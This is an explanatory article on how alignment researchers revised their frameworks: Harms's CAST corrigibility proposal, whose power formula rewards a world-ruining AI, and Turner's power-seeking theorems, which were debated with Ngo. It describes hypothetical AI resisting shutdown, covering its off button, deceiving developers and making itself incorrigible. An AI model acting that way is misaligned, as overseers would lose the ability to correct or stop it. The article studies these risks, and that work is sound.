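# How authors of alignment frameworks on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum have revised or abandoned their own work

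## What is a forum alignment framework, and in what ways can its author revise it?

AI alignment is research on how to make AI systems, including ones far more capable than today's, do what the people who build and use them intend. Much of its theory first appeared on two connected websites, LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, where researchers publish posts and readers respond in comments. Some of these posts set out a framework, a named set of concepts, definitions or results that the author proposes as a way to think about alignment or to solve it. The author who first sets out a framework is its originator.

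Several originators have since found errors in their frameworks, taken back claims about what the frameworks are good for, or left them for other work. Newcomers to the field still read the original posts, so it matters a good deal how and where an originator records a change of mind.

### LessWrong and the Alignment Forum

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had written on the group blog Overcoming Bias since 2006, started LessWrong in 2009. He also co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the dangers of advanced AI. LessWrong's team describes the site in its FAQ as a community for improving reasoning and decision-making. They say it has many AI posts partly because Yudkowsky's essays attracted readers interested in both reasoning and AI, and partly because AI research helps people think about how minds work. One team member interprets the site's name as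 a reminder that everyone holds some false beliefs but can come to hold fewer.

The AI Alignment Forum is narrower than LessWrong. According to the EA Forum's *AI Alignment Forum* entry, it replaced the Agent Foundations Forum, which dated from about 2015, and opened officially on 29 October 2018 after a beta that July. Habryka (2018), LessWrong's lead developer, wrote in *Announcing the new AI Alignment Forum* that one core goal was to make it easier for new people to start technical alignment research. According to the forum's 2021 *Welcome & FAQ!*, it had several hundred contributors, about two thousand posts and nine thousand comments, but only some 50 to 100 members could post directly. From August 2021, anyone else could submit a post and expect a decision within three days.

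LessWrong and the Alignment Forum share one database. Anything a member publishes on the Alignment Forum automatically appears on LessWrong, but a LessWrong post or comment appears on the Alignment Forum only if a member or administrator promotes it. The same framework can therefore have different comments on each site, and someone who reads it on the Alignment Forum may miss an objection that a non-member left on LessWrong.

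Neither site sends posts to referees for a technical check before publication. The Alignment Forum's team does vet members and submissions heavily, and it claims higher standards of quality than LessWrong's. Administrators decide whether a non-member's submission is a good fit for the site, and the team's rule of thumb for suitable content is a thought that a researcher would raise at a workshop or with a colleague in the lab. The team then relies on readers' votes to judge quality, and it argues that voting and immediate publication suit a young field better than journals do. LessWrong asks users to vote up what they want to see more of, and it gives more weight to votes from users with high scores. A post with a high score has therefore interested established users, but possibly none of them checked its proofs.

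In *Review AI Alignment posts*, a member of the LessWrong team reports that many people in the field want more of a review process, and offers LessWrong's annual review as a stopgap. There, users vote on posts from an earlier year and write assessments of them. Authors can also take part, and an author's assessment of their own old post is called a self-review.

Academic surveys can omit the forums entirely. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), a systematic review of peer-reviewed work on AI safety, lists the absence of LessWrong and the Alignment Forum among its limitations, because the two sites are central to discussion of the subject in some communities. If a framework never became a journal or conference paper, there may be no other publication where a correction could appear, and readers depend on what the originator writes on the forum.

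A commenter on *Agent foundations reminds me of continental philosophy*, a 2026 LessWrong post, complained that research programmes in agent foundations, the abstract theory of agents, proceed "fairly independently". The commenter also said that the field has no great way of building on progress when someone makes it, and cited the work on corrigibility as evidence.

### Posts and sequences

A large framework rarely fits in one post. LessWrong lets any member arrange posts in a sequence, an ordered set with its own contents page. Alex Turner, posting as TurnTrout (2019), used fifteen posts under three headings in *Reframing Impact* to set out a theory of why some events matter a great deal to people and how one might limit the impact of an AI system.

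Each post in a sequence keeps its own page, score and comments. In the seventh post of Turner's sequence, he and Logan Riggs argue that seeking power is often useful for reaching very different goals. That post has 160 points and 39 comments, while no other post in the sequence has more than 97 points. Many readers probably came to it by a direct link and did not read the six posts before it or the conclusion eight posts later. They would miss a correction on the contents page or in the conclusion.

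A framework can also have parts of quite different kinds. *CAST* (Harms, 2024), short for Corrigibility As Singular Target, proposes that developers make corrigibility, roughly a willingness to accept correction, the only goal of an AI system. Max Harms, a MIRI researcher writing in a personal capacity, presented it in an overview and six numbered posts. They contain an intuitive description of the concept, advice to developers, a guess about how nearly corrigible systems will change over time, and some mathematics. Either the mathematics or the advice could be wrong without the other being wrong.

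### Reward, policy, utility and corrigibility

Most of the frameworks use a few technical terms, and one small example can illustrate them all. Suppose a household robot has ten rooms to clean.

A reward function is a rule that attaches a number to each situation the robot can be in, or to each action it can take. Here the designer gives one point for every room that the robot cleans and nothing for anything else. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each situation, for instance "if this room is dirty, clean it; otherwise go to the next". An optimal policy collects the most reward possible. In symbols, if R(s) is the reward in situation s, and the robot passes through the situations s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, an optimal policy gives the highest possible expected value of

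R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + …

The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much weight later rewards get. For the robot, γ is 1, so the points add up without discounting.

Suppose the robot now has an off button, and the owner wants to press it after the fourth room because a child is asleep in the fifth. If the robot stops there, it collects 4 points. If it covers the button beforehand and carries on, it collects 10. The optimal policy is therefore to cover the button, even though the designer put no penalty for being switched off into the reward function. Adding a reward for being switched off doesn't solve the problem. If that reward is 8 points, stopping after the fourth room brings 12 points, which beats the 10 for carrying on undisturbed, but cleaning all ten rooms and then provoking the owner into pressing the button brings 18.

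A utility function also consists of numbers, but it assigns them to whole outcomes and describes what an agent prefers. An agent with a given utility function chooses the action with the highest expected utility. The reward function is what the designer uses to train or score the robot. Training may or may not give the robot preferences that match the reward function, or any utility function at all, and Turner reconsidered his own theorems partly because of this question.

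An AI system is corrigible if it lets its operators correct it, change it or shut it down without resistance. For example, a corrigible robot stops when its owner presses the stop button, leaves the button uncovered, and does not manipulate the owner into or out of pressing it. Nate Soares and three co-authors set out the problem of building such systems in a 2015 paper, *Corrigibility*. Researchers disagree about whether corrigibility is one property or several. Harms writes that for most of his career he thought it was a mix of desirable features, perhaps incompatible with being an agent at all, but that he later concluded it was a single, fairly simple property.

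### Four kinds of revision

A revision record is any public text in which an originator says that a framework, or part of it, has changed or no longer stands. It may be a line added to the original post, a comment below it, a self-review or a new post. The originators revised their work in four ways, and what a reader should believe afterwards depends on which one they used.

An author may withdraw a claim as false, as Harms did when he added to his overview that his attempted formalism had "failed catastrophically". Readers should then drop the claim and whatever the author derived from it, and examine the rest of the framework piece by piece.

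Sometimes an author stands by a result but withdraws a claim about what it implies. Turner, for example, no longer thinks his power-seeking theorems bear on trained AI systems in the way he first claimed. A reader can still cite such a theorem for what it proves, but not for the wider conclusion. This kind of revision is easy to miss because the proof itself is still correct.

An author may also declare that a whole research programme has failed, as MIRI's leaders did in 2020 with the work they had begun in 2017. This can mean that the approach cannot work, or only that the people pursuing it no longer expect it to work in time. Individual results from the programme may still be sound.

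Finally, an author may stop working on a framework without saying so, as when a sequence breaks off and the author's next posts are about something else. With no record of a revision, later readers have to guess whether the author lost confidence or just changed jobs. This kind is also the hardest to establish, because a search can miss a statement that may be deep in a comment thread or in a recorded interview.

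### Five checks on a revision record

The AI Alignment Forum's team hopes that the site will serve as "the archive and library of the field", and people do use it that way. Its *How do I get started in AI Alignment research?* recommends four introductory sequences, including Paul Christiano's *Iterated Amplification*. One newcomer commented that in late 2021 the list was the first clear advice they had found, and that they followed it quite literally, starting with the sequence at the top. A reader like this has not followed the authors' work and does not know what they have published since.

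The five checks below are for comparing the cases from that reader's position. Neither forum asks its authors to meet them, and the originators did not write with them in mind. They assess only how well an originator recorded a revision, so an originator could pass all five and still have been wrong to revise.

1. Can a reader see the revision record from the original page? Links and citations lead to the old post. If the originator announces the change only in a new post, the people who learn of it are mostly those who already follow the originator's work. With a sequence the check applies to the particular post that contains the claim.

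2. Does the originator name the claim that he or she withdraws? Harms's overview alone contains more than a dozen claims. A general remark that the author's views have changed would leave a reader unsure which of them to drop, and might lower confidence in all of them equally.

3. Does the originator give the reason? With a reason a reader can judge whether the revision is justified, and a researcher with a similar idea can see whether the same fault affects it. *A quick list of some problems in AI alignment as a field*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, contains the complaint that nobody else could double-check MIRI's work or learn from its mistakes, which left others either to repeat those mistakes or to trust the institute blindly.

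4. Does the originator say what survives? Readers can err in both directions here. Some will throw out a sound definition because a theorem next to it failed, and others will keep an inference whose support has gone. The originator usually knows best which parts depend on which.

5. Does the record carry a date? Posts and comments that link to Harms's overview run from June 2024 to March 2026, and he published his fullest self-criticism, *Serious Flaws in CAST*, on 19 November 2025. Only with that date can a reader tell which of those writers could have known about the flaws when they relied on the framework.

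## How did Max Harms find that his own definition of corrigibility rewarded disaster?

In June 2024, Max Harms published post 3b of CAST, which contained a formula for measuring how corrigible an AI system is. In November 2025 he reported that a powerful AI could score best on this formula by ruining the world, and he withdrew it. He kept the rest of the proposal, with two further corrections.

### One goal, and a miss that people can correct

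Harms's corrigible agent works for a principal, meaning the person or small group in charge. The agent treats itself as a tool that may have faults, and it tries to keep the principal able to find and fix them. When the principal asks for coffee, it checks that the cup won't burn anyone and that nothing will spill before bringing it. It also carries out orders that a good person would refuse, after making sure that the principal understands the consequences. *Corrigibility as a Singular Target* (Potham and Harms, 2025), a short paper that restates the proposal for large AI models, gives a strict example. The principal tells an agent to throw away all the food in the pantry, and the agent gives the unexpired cans to a food bank. Potham and Harms count this agent as not corrigible because it is pursuing something other than the principal's power to correct it.

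Harms wants corrigibility to be the only goal because almost every other goal gives an agent a reason to resist correction. An AI that wants to make paperclips, for example, will make fewer of them if somebody changes what it wants. If developers train a system to be corrigible and ethical in equal parts, training will probably produce a crude version of ethics, and the system may defend it against its developers, by deceiving them if necessary.

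He also doubts that pursuing another goal would reliably make an AI corrigible. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, had argued that an AI that serves people's short-term preferences will let them switch it off, because that is what they prefer. Harms replies that such an AI may be slightly wrong about what people prefer. If it overrates happiness, for example, it may conclude that admitting the error would lead to less happiness, and so not admit it.

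Harms expects training to miss its target, so his proposal also depends on what happens after a miss. He argues that training has a better chance of landing close to corrigibility than to human values, because corrigibility is a much simpler concept, and that a nearly corrigible agent will let its principal make it more corrigible. He compares training to throwing a marble onto a landscape of possible goals. Corrigibility lies at the bottom of a basin, so a marble that lands on the slope can roll down with the developers' help, while human values are a tiny spot on flat ground, where a marble that lands nearby stays put. In practice, the developers would train a system on examples of corrigible behaviour, give it gradually less familiar tasks in the laboratory, look for lapses, add those to the training data and repeat.

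In 2024 Harms presented the counterargument that a system learning to be competent also learns to protect itself from damage, which pushes it against accepting correction. He borrowed the word "anti-natural" to describe this property of corrigibility, and wrote that he could not tell whether the basin or this opposing pressure would prove stronger.

### The formula for power

In post 3b, Harms tried to express mathematically what the other posts describe in stories. He defined the corrigibility of an AI's policy as the product of two factors. One is how closely the principal's values resemble what they would have been if the AI had done nothing, a factor meant to discourage brainwashing. The other is how much the policy increases the principal's power compared with doing nothing, and the mistake was in how he defined power.

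A person has power, in Harms's sense, when their values shape the world through their actions. He wrote this as a difference between two averages:

power(x) = E[v(d)] − E[v(d′)]

- x is the environment, including whatever the AI has arranged in advance.
- v and v′ are two value functions, rules that attach a number to each outcome. The formula draws them independently from a fixed distribution Q, which gives simple value functions more weight.
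- a is the action that a person with values v takes in environment x, and a′ is the action that a person with values v′ takes.
- d is the outcome when a person has values v′ but takes action a.
- d′ is the outcome when a person has values v′ and takes the matching action a′.
- E is the average over all these draws.

Both terms score the outcome by v. The first measures how well things turn out when a person acts on v, and the second measures how well they turn out when the person acts on unrelated values. If the two are equal, it makes no difference which values the person acts on, and the person has no power.

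Oddly, d pairs the action of one set of values with a person who holds another. Harms explains it with a queen, Alice, whose servants bring her meals. She rates pizza at 80, cake at 10 and broccoli at −50, and she orders her favourite nine times out of ten. If the servants bring what she ordered 70 per cent of the time, her meals are worth 44.5 on average. Somebody with random tastes would order each food equally often, and by Alice's ratings those meals would be worth 13.3 on average. Her power is the difference, about 31. If the servants never make a mistake, her meals are worth 70 and her power rises to about 57. Harms then imagines servants who ignore her orders, read her body language and always bring her favourite. She eats pizza every day, but her power is zero because her orders make no difference. A formula that measured only whether she got what she wanted would not capture this.

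He also fixed Q in advance because, if the formula used the AI's actual beliefs about the principal's values, the AI could raise the score by making those values more random.

Harms applied the measure to a toy version of the shutdown problem, in which a person may or may not press a stop button. He argued that a policy maximising the measure would keep the person able to express a wish and then act on whatever the person said, including an order to shut down. He thought this was a better answer to the toy problem than any he had seen elsewhere.

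Harms wrote that the formula was certainly wrong in places, that its factor for changed values would hinder people from improving their own values, and that building the training of a very capable AI around it would be a grave mistake. He rejected one extension, which averaged corrigibility over time, because an AI once ordered to make paperclips would have leaned towards making them forever, whatever the principal said later. He also remarked that an AI could raise the score by making the worlds that suit some values look bad by the standards of other values, and that he was unsure how much the second term should worry him. That remark nearly identified the error he found seventeen months later.

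### How ruin outscores obedience

In early November 2025, a reader asked in a comment on post 3b why the AI would not simply control what the principal does, for instance by making Alice order pizza if pizza is easiest to provide. Harms answered that Alice would then have zero power, because her order would no longer depend on her values. When asked whether the formula could cover another case, he replied that his answer was turning into a long piece of mathematics. Harms says he found the flaw while working on a toy problem for a LessWrong user called Towards_Keeperhood.

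He made two simplifying assumptions to isolate it. People's actions reveal exactly which values they acted on, and the AI is powerful enough to bring about any outcome it likes. The AI's behaviour then comes down to a function f with two inputs, the values a person holds and the values that the person's action reveals. The formula becomes

power(x) = E[v(f(v′, v)) − v(f(v′, v′))]

In the first term a person holds v′ but acts on v, while in the second they both hold and act on v′. Harms originally reasoned that the AI could not do much harm through the second term, because there it sees only v′ and cannot specifically aim for outcomes that are bad under v. He concluded that the best available policy was to obey the person's action. He had overlooked that the AI can choose an outcome that is bad under v without knowing v, since some outcomes are terrible by almost any standard. It can also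 tell the two terms apart, because the inputs always match in the second.

An example simpler than Harms's general argument shows the size of the effect. Alice is equally likely to be a pizza lover or a cake lover. Her favourite is worth 1 to her, the other food 0, and a ruined world −10 whichever food she prefers. An obedient AI serves whatever she orders. A ruinous AI checks whether she ordered her favourite, then ruins the world if she did and serves the order if she didn't.

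Take the case where v is the pizza lover's values and v′ the cake lover's. In the first term Alice loves cake but orders pizza. Both AIs bring pizza, which is worth 1 by the standard of v. In the second term she loves cake and orders cake. The obedient AI brings cake, worth 0 by the standard of v, and its score is 1 − 0 = 1. The ruinous AI ruins the world, worth −10, and its score is 1 − (−10) = 11. When v and v′ are the same, the two terms are identical and cancel. All four combinations are equally likely:

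| v | v′ | Obedient AI | Ruinous AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| pizza | pizza | 1 − 1 = 0 | −10 − (−10) = 0 |
| pizza | cake | 1 − 0 = 1 | 1 − (−10) = 11 |
| cake | pizza | 1 − 0 = 1 | 1 − (−10) = 11 |
| cake | cake | 1 − 1 = 0 | −10 − (−10) = 0 |
| Average | | 2 ÷ 4 = 0.5 | 22 ÷ 4 = 5.5 |

No other policy scores higher than 5.5 here, because the first term can contribute at most 1 and the second at most 10. The ruinous AI's score rises as the ruined world gets worse. If that world were worth −100, the ruinous AI would score 50.5 and the obedient one would still score 0.5.

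The real Alice orders whichever she loves, pizza or cake, so she always gets the ruined world. The ruinous AI obeys only when her order doesn't match her tastes. The formula includes such cases, but they hardly ever happen in life. Harms's other factor, which discourages changing the principal's values, gives no protection in his one-step model, because the AI can leave Alice's values as they are and ruin everything else.

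Harms thinks that such an AI would probably first make itself incorrigible, then turn as much of the universe as it could into garbage. He thinks it might also torture people and look for aliens to treat the same way, since Q covers the values of any possible being and the AI is rewarded for producing what most of them would loathe. He takes the episode as very weak evidence that a sign error in an AI's objective could cause suffering on a vast scale, and he advises extreme caution about putting a minus sign in front of anything that stands for human values.

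### Two repairs

Deleting the second term and maximising the first alone fixes the example. The obedient AI gives people what they order in all four cases and scores 1, while the ruinous AI scores (−10 + 1 + 1 − 10) ÷ 4 = −4.5. But Harms objected that this could go wrong when orders are less clear than "pizza". If the principal's words fit several sets of values, the AI does best by serving the most common ones, and most values are easier to satisfy with more power. The AI might therefore gather power for itself until the principal cleared up the ambiguity. It would still have an incentive to help the principal speak clearly, but the possibility of it gathering power worried Harms.

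His other repair keeps the second term and draws a third set of values, v*, for the person in it. In the simplified notation the score becomes

E[v(f(v′, v)) − v(f(v*, v′))]

The inputs now match no more often in the second term than in the first, so the AI gains nothing by treating matches differently. In the example, the ruinous AI averages −4.5 on the first term and −4.75 on the second, so it scores 0.25, less than the obedient AI's 1 − 0.5 = 0.5.

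Harms rejected this version because it is more complicated, keeps the minus sign and still doesn't capture what he means by power. The minus sign can do harm even without any matching. Suppose the AI could also serve a pizza that pizza lovers enjoy as much as before but cake lovers would rate at −10, and a cake with the reverse ratings. Serving these would score 1 − (−4.5) = 5.5, against 0.5 for the ordinary food, so the repaired formula would still reward giving people what they want in the form that others hate most. Harms also points out that the calculation cannot remove the real connection between a person's values and what the AI observes, so developers would have to teach the AI to ignore what it knows. He decided to discard the formalism except as a cautionary tale, and told readers that the most important change was to stop trusting his mathematics.

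One reviewer on LessWrong expects that somebody will find a plausible patch, and mentions halving the second term, which the reviewer thinks would prevent the ruin but not the hoarding of resources on the user's behalf. If this means the second term of Harms's simplified formula, the change works in the example with two tastes, where the obedient AI scores 0.75 and the ruinous one 0.5. It fails with three tastes, where the ruinous AI scores 2.33 and the obedient one 0.83.

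### Does the formula matter?

A reviewer of *0. CAST*, the overview, thinks most people still underestimate the sequence's importance. When asked about the flaws, the reviewer said they had paid little attention to the formalism, and that it was unclear why a formalism would matter under current ways of building AI. Developers train today's systems largely on examples and feedback, which doesn't require writing corrigibility as an equation.

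Harms's own advice in 2024 supports this reply. He said that anyone training a corrigible system would do better to have it imitate well-chosen examples than to approximate his formula, which would be impossible to compute at scale. Much of what Potham and Harms propose also works without the formula. Their appendix consists of short stories and a quiz meant to teach a language model the concept. They call it "anapartistic", an invented word, because "corrigibility" already has distracting associations for such models.

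There are two reasons to think the failure still matters. First, Harms offered the formula in the overview as a sign that his intuitive notion was clear enough to turn into mathematics, and CAST relies heavily on the claim that corrigibility is one simple property. That claim may well be true, but this attempt no longer supports it. Second, some of the researchers behind the 2015 paper *Corrigibility*, quoted by a reader in a comment on post 3b, compare the problem to teaching addition. Someone who knows a few sums but not the general rule will struggle to choose training examples or to test whether a learner has grasped the rule. Developers who train on examples without an exact account of corrigibility are in a similar position.

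One reader suggested publishing the failed formula as an exercise, with a warning that it is dangerously broken, so that people could practise finding the fault. The reader considers such practice in attacking ambitious theory rare and important.

### The basin and the missing feedback

Harms's other two corrections concern the hope that developers could repair an AI that was almost corrigible. He credits both largely to Jeremy Gillen, a former MIRI research fellow. Liron Shapira published a debate between the two men on his podcast, *Doom Debates*, on 14 November 2025, five days before Harms posted his self-criticism.

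They agreed on a good deal. Gillen called corrigibility a really good target, because it would let people make a mistake and survive it. Harms said nobody should be trying to build a superintelligence now, and that CAST is advice for companies that insist on doing so. He claimed only that it might leave them "five problems to solve instead of six". They differed over the method, because Gillen does not believe that developers can reach corrigibility by finding and patching lapses. He said engineering corrigibility into an AI system would be the right thing to do if people had a much deeper understanding of how such systems work.

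In *Serious Flaws in CAST* Harms accepts much of this objection. The picture of a basin places AI systems by how close they are to perfect corrigibility, so a near miss is close to the goal by definition. For a developer, two systems are close if a small change to the program turns one into the other. These two kinds of closeness may not match. Harms imagines that no neural network can be perfectly corrigible, though some can come very close. Such a network would seem to be well inside the basin, yet reaching perfect corrigibility would require building an almost entirely new kind of mind. Small adjustments might be enough in practice, but he now treats that as a substantial extra assumption. The larger changes he had recommended could throw a system out of the basin altogether.

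One reader was not convinced this was decisive, since developers may not need to make large changes, and if they do, they can take care to land in the basin again. Another asked how developers could tell whether they were in the basin.

Harms's third correction concerns the warning signs that developers see in the laboratory. The developers of a very powerful AI have to rely on these signs because a failure in use might be irreversible. But each time they train away a lapse, they may remove the sign and leave the underlying fault. Harms now expects the useful signs to vanish quickly, long before a system is corrigible enough to cope with unfamiliar conditions. After that, only a good theory of how minds work would tell developers where to look for the remaining faults.

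Harms had already raised part of this worry in 2024, when he wrote that the most likely way for CAST to fail was for a laboratory to mistake surface behaviour for real corrigibility, release a series of weak models without harm, and then release a strong one. He has since become more pessimistic about how long careful testing would keep revealing anything. Gillen approved the text of this correction before publication. Harms was unsure whether John Wentworth, who had also helped convince him, would endorse it.

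The reviewer who gave little weight to the formalism also responded to these points, arguing that the basin idea exaggerates a real advantage and that the loss of feedback is a problem for current training and testing methods, not for corrigibility as a target. This is fair about the target, but Harms had also presented CAST as something developers could attempt with current methods, and that part of the proposal is now considerably weaker. Another reader never expected corrigibility to hold at very high levels of capability, but still wants it for the useful work that somewhat less capable systems could do.

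Harms still believes that CAST is basically right. He thinks corrigibility is simpler and less philosophically difficult than human values, that mixing it with other goals risks those goals crowding it out, and that developers are more likely to recover from a near miss at corrigibility than from one at goodness. The last claim depends on the basin picture that he has just qualified, so it is now a better reason to prefer corrigibility as the less bad of two risky options than to be confident in either.

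### Where Harms recorded the change

In a separate post, *Serious Flaws in CAST*, Harms apologises to anyone he misled and says he has added warnings to the original sequence. Post 3b now opens with a warning in capital letters that calls the formalism "critically flawed" and directs readers to the new post. The overview mentions the failure directly below its claims for the formula, and an added section at the end of its summary lists all three corrections. Harms says there that his self-criticism does not invalidate everything of value in CAST.

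A reader who arrives at the formula therefore learns at once that it is wrong, and can follow the link to find the reason and the date. The caution about the basin argument is easier to miss. It is in the overview, so someone who follows a link straight to post 1, where Harms sets out the argument at length, won't see it. An undated copy of post 1 has no warning at the top or beside the argument, though the copy may be older than the edits.

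Potham and Harms published their paper in June 2025, five months before the correction, so its first version has no warning. One of several training methods they propose is to reward a system directly according to a formal measure of corrigibility, for which they cite post 3b. A reader who follows that citation will find the warning there. They also describe the basin as a key insight, citing post 1, but leave out the opposing push that Harms had described alongside it a year earlier.

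Nobody seems to have trained a system on the formula in the meantime. In an interview with Robert Wiblin recorded on 19 October 2025, Harms said that essentially no empirical work had followed CAST, and he asked for collaborators. The flaw came to light a month later through theoretical analysis.

Harms writes that none of the researchers who read the sequence seem to have noticed the flaw, but that few people had examined the mathematics and, as far as he knows, no other MIRI researcher had checked it seriously. The LessWrong scores are consistent with this. In the list of linked posts below the overview, post 3b has 26 points, the fewest of the six numbered posts, while the post of intuitive examples has 76 and *Serious Flaws in CAST* has 109.

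## What did Alex Turner take back about the power-seeking theorems?

Alex Turner still considers his power-seeking theorems correct, but he has stopped believing that theorems about optimal policies tell people much about the AI systems developers actually train. He and his co-authors proved that, for most reward functions, an optimal policy keeps its options open and avoids shutdown. On 16 May 2023 he added a note to the top of the forum post that had introduced this result, calling the post "correct in its narrow technical claims, and practically irrelevant to alignment".

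### Power as a choice of futures

The theorems come from *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019), which the team revised several times. Some researchers expected any highly intelligent AI to gather resources and resist shutdown, because both help with almost any goal. Others thought this fear came from imagining machines as people. Turner's team wanted to replace these intuitions with proofs, so they modeled a "highly intelligent agent" as an optimal policy and asked what optimal policies usually do.

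Their setting is a finite Markov decision process, a simple model of step-by-step decisions with a limited number of states and actions. The agent always sees the complete state, and the next state depends only on the current state, the action, and sometimes chance. In Pac-Man, for example, the state is whatever is on the screen. The team kept the environment fixed and varied the reward function.

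They define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. Money gives a person power in this sense because it helps with many different plans. Their measure, which they write in capitals to distinguish it from the everyday word, is

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V*(s) − R(s)]

- s is the state whose POWER one wants to know.
- R is a reward function, drawn at random from a chosen distribution.
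- V*(s) is the most discounted reward that an agent can expect to collect from s onwards under R.
- γ is the discount factor.
- E is the average over all the draws of R.

Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for being in s now, which the agent can no longer influence. The fraction in front turns the total future reward into an average per step.

At the end of its working day, the household robot can let its owner switch it off for good, or it can carry on into the hallway and from there choose a permanent parking place in the kitchen, the study or the porch. If each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, a robot that is switched off gets 1/2 on average, for ever. From the hallway it can go to the best of three places, and the highest of three such random numbers is 3/4 on average. The hallway therefore has a POWER of 3/4 and the off state a POWER of 1/2, so carrying on seeks more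 POWER than switching off. With n places to choose from, the hallway's POWER would be n/(n + 1).

An agent can gain POWER and later give it up to get what it wants, just as people earn money and then spend it. When the robot parks in the kitchen, it gives up the option of going to the study or the porch.

### Counting reward functions

An optimal robot may still prefer to be off under some reward functions. The theorems are about how many reward functions lead to that preference, so it matters how one counts them.

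Suppose the four final states have the rewards 4, 3, 2 and 1 in some order, and only the long-run average counts, so the reward for passing through the hallway makes no difference. There are 24 ways to assign the rewards. Shutdown is best in the 6 where it gets the 4, and in the other 18 the robot does best by carrying on.

One can reach the same ratio by swapping. Start from an assignment that makes shutdown best, and exchange its reward with that of each parking place in turn:

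| Change | Off | Kitchen | Study | Porch | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | Off |
| Swap off and kitchen | 3 | 4 | 2 | 1 | Kitchen |
| Swap off and study | 2 | 3 | 4 | 1 | Study |
| Swap off and porch | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 | Porch |

Each of the six assignments that favour shutdown leads in this way to three that favour carrying on, and no two lead to the same one. The proofs apply this idea to much larger environments.

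Turner and colleagues define an orbit as all the reward functions made by shuffling the same numbers. They say that an action tends to be optimal if, in every orbit, at least as many reward functions favour it as favour the alternative. This is weaker than "most" in the ordinary sense, because an even split would satisfy it, though they also give conditions that rule out the reverse tendency. The theorem doesn't guarantee a 3 to 1 majority like the one in the robot example.

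Earlier versions of the theorems instead assumed that each state's reward was an independent random draw from the same distribution. In *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, a forum post written with Logan Riggs, Turner explained that the assumption was meant to exclude silly cases, such as a world where only candy brings any reward. On 21 July 2021, he added a note to the post saying that the theorems no longer needed the assumption.

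Counting every shuffled reward function equally is still a choice. The team concede in a footnote that people might be more likely to specify some members of an orbit than others. Developers usually try to write a good reward function, and somebody who wants a robot to accept shutdown will not pick at random from the 24. The team reply only that it may be hard to find reward functions that don't encourage harmful power-seeking.

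### What the proofs cover

The shutdown result is about an agent that maximises its average reward over an endless future. Such an agent eventually settles in one state or a cycle of states. The off state is only one of many places to settle, so for most reward functions the best place is somewhere else. The agent can pass through an ordinary state and move on, but it can't leave the off state, so it must avoid shutdown if it would do better elsewhere. In Pac-Man, walking into a ghost leads to a single "game over" state, while staying alive leaves thousands of other final states within reach. For most reward functions, the best policy therefore avoids the ghost, even if the reward has nothing to do with the usual score.

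The team also proved a result that holds for every discount factor, but it requires one branch of the environment to contain a copy of the other, a kind of symmetry they describe as hard to satisfy.

Optimal policies don't always seek POWER. Turner and colleagues describe a small environment in which one action leads to a state with a POWER of 3/4 and another to a state with a POWER of 2/3. When rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1, the second action is still optimal for two thirds of reward functions. Turner kept this counterexample in his dissertation, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022).

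The team also conjectured, without proving it, that agents who care about the distant future would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others. They wrote that they did not yet formally understand when agents that seek POWER take it away from other agents. They warned that real tasks are often only partly observable, that learned policies are rarely optimal, and that the results "do not mathematically *prove*" that a superintelligent AI would seek power. Even so, they expected the key conclusions to carry over to more realistic cases. Turner therefore already knew that trained systems are rarely optimal, but he had not yet questioned whether a reward function describes their goals.

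### The exchange with Richard Ngo

Richard Ngo, an alignment researcher, questioned both points in a long exchange of comments with Turner between the paper's first version in December 2019 and its sequel in June 2022. At the time, Turner described his theorems as covering only finite, fully observable problems.

Turner had claimed that most reward functions lead to agents that seek power. Part of his reason was that rewards usually add up over time, so an agent that stays safe can go on collecting them.

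Ngo answered that this depends on how the agent develops. He thought a brilliant planner with no goals would probably come to seek power if it were trained on a random reward function. But developers start from a neural network with random weights, which would probably get stuck in some crude behaviour under the same training and never form anything like a goal. Developers also choose the reward functions while the system is becoming more capable. Turner agreed that the course of training mattered, and said he had mostly been discussing optimal policies.

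Ngo then wrote that "thinking about optimal policies at all is misguided". He argued that the optimal human, judged by reproductive success, would probably be born with vast amounts of knowledge, and that studying such a human would teach us nothing about real people.

Turner disagreed. He argued that researchers often train agents with algorithms that provably reach the optimal policy eventually, though he admitted that the proofs cover methods that keep a separate entry for every state, which nobody uses for serious tasks. He also argued that optimal behaviour is easier to study than nearly optimal behaviour. He compared his approach to that of a physicist who starts with a spherical cow and then asks which features of real cows matter enough to add.

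Ngo replied that a simple model can also leave people understanding less than before. A table with the best action for every state is a cheat sheet, he wrote, and it resembles skill only in very simple cases. In his version of the joke, the physicist can model the cow as a sphere only by giving it infinite weight. The model seems to predict that the cow will roll downhill, but it actually predicts that the cow will swallow the hill. He added that he knew almost nothing about optimal play in the strategy game StarCraft but was still confident that AlphaStar, a program that plays it, would not take over the world.

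Turner defended his theory as a guide to what a superintelligence would not do. He couldn't predict how the chess champion Garry Kasparov would open a game, but he could predict that Kasparov wouldn't let him force checkmate in two moves. Likewise, if people can see that an agent can achieve most goals better by staying on, a more intelligent agent can see it too. He also sketched a definition that used the policy a given algorithm produces instead of the optimal policy.

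Ngo ended with two further points. If a trained system seeks power, it does so to achieve the goals it has learned, which are distinct from the reward that training increases. Those learned goals may also be quite unlike the range of possible reward functions. For instance, neural networks might be good at learning rules of conduct but bad at learning to plan towards outcomes, in which case nearly every reward function would produce a system without power-seeking tendencies. Turner agreed that this was an important consideration but remained "highly skeptical" that his idealised theory made anyone reason worse.

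Turner later returned to the thread and wrote that Ngo had been "very right", and that not listening to him was "a serious error" that had made Turner's own work much less impactful. He still thought the theorems had something interesting to offer about a utility function inside an agent, defined over the concepts the agent plans with, but not about the optimal policy for a reward function. This comment is probably from 2022 or later, because it relies on a distinction Turner worked out that year.

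In between, he had drawn a different lesson from the theorems. In a September 2021 interview with Daniel Filan on the podcast AXRP, he called maximising an objective an "unnatural or improper frame" for producing the properties that people want from a very powerful AI. He based this on the theorems, which cover agents that survey all the outcomes they could bring about and pick the best by some rule. At that point Turner worried that developers might build such a maximiser. By 2022 he doubted that training with rewards would produce one.

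### Reward as a training signal

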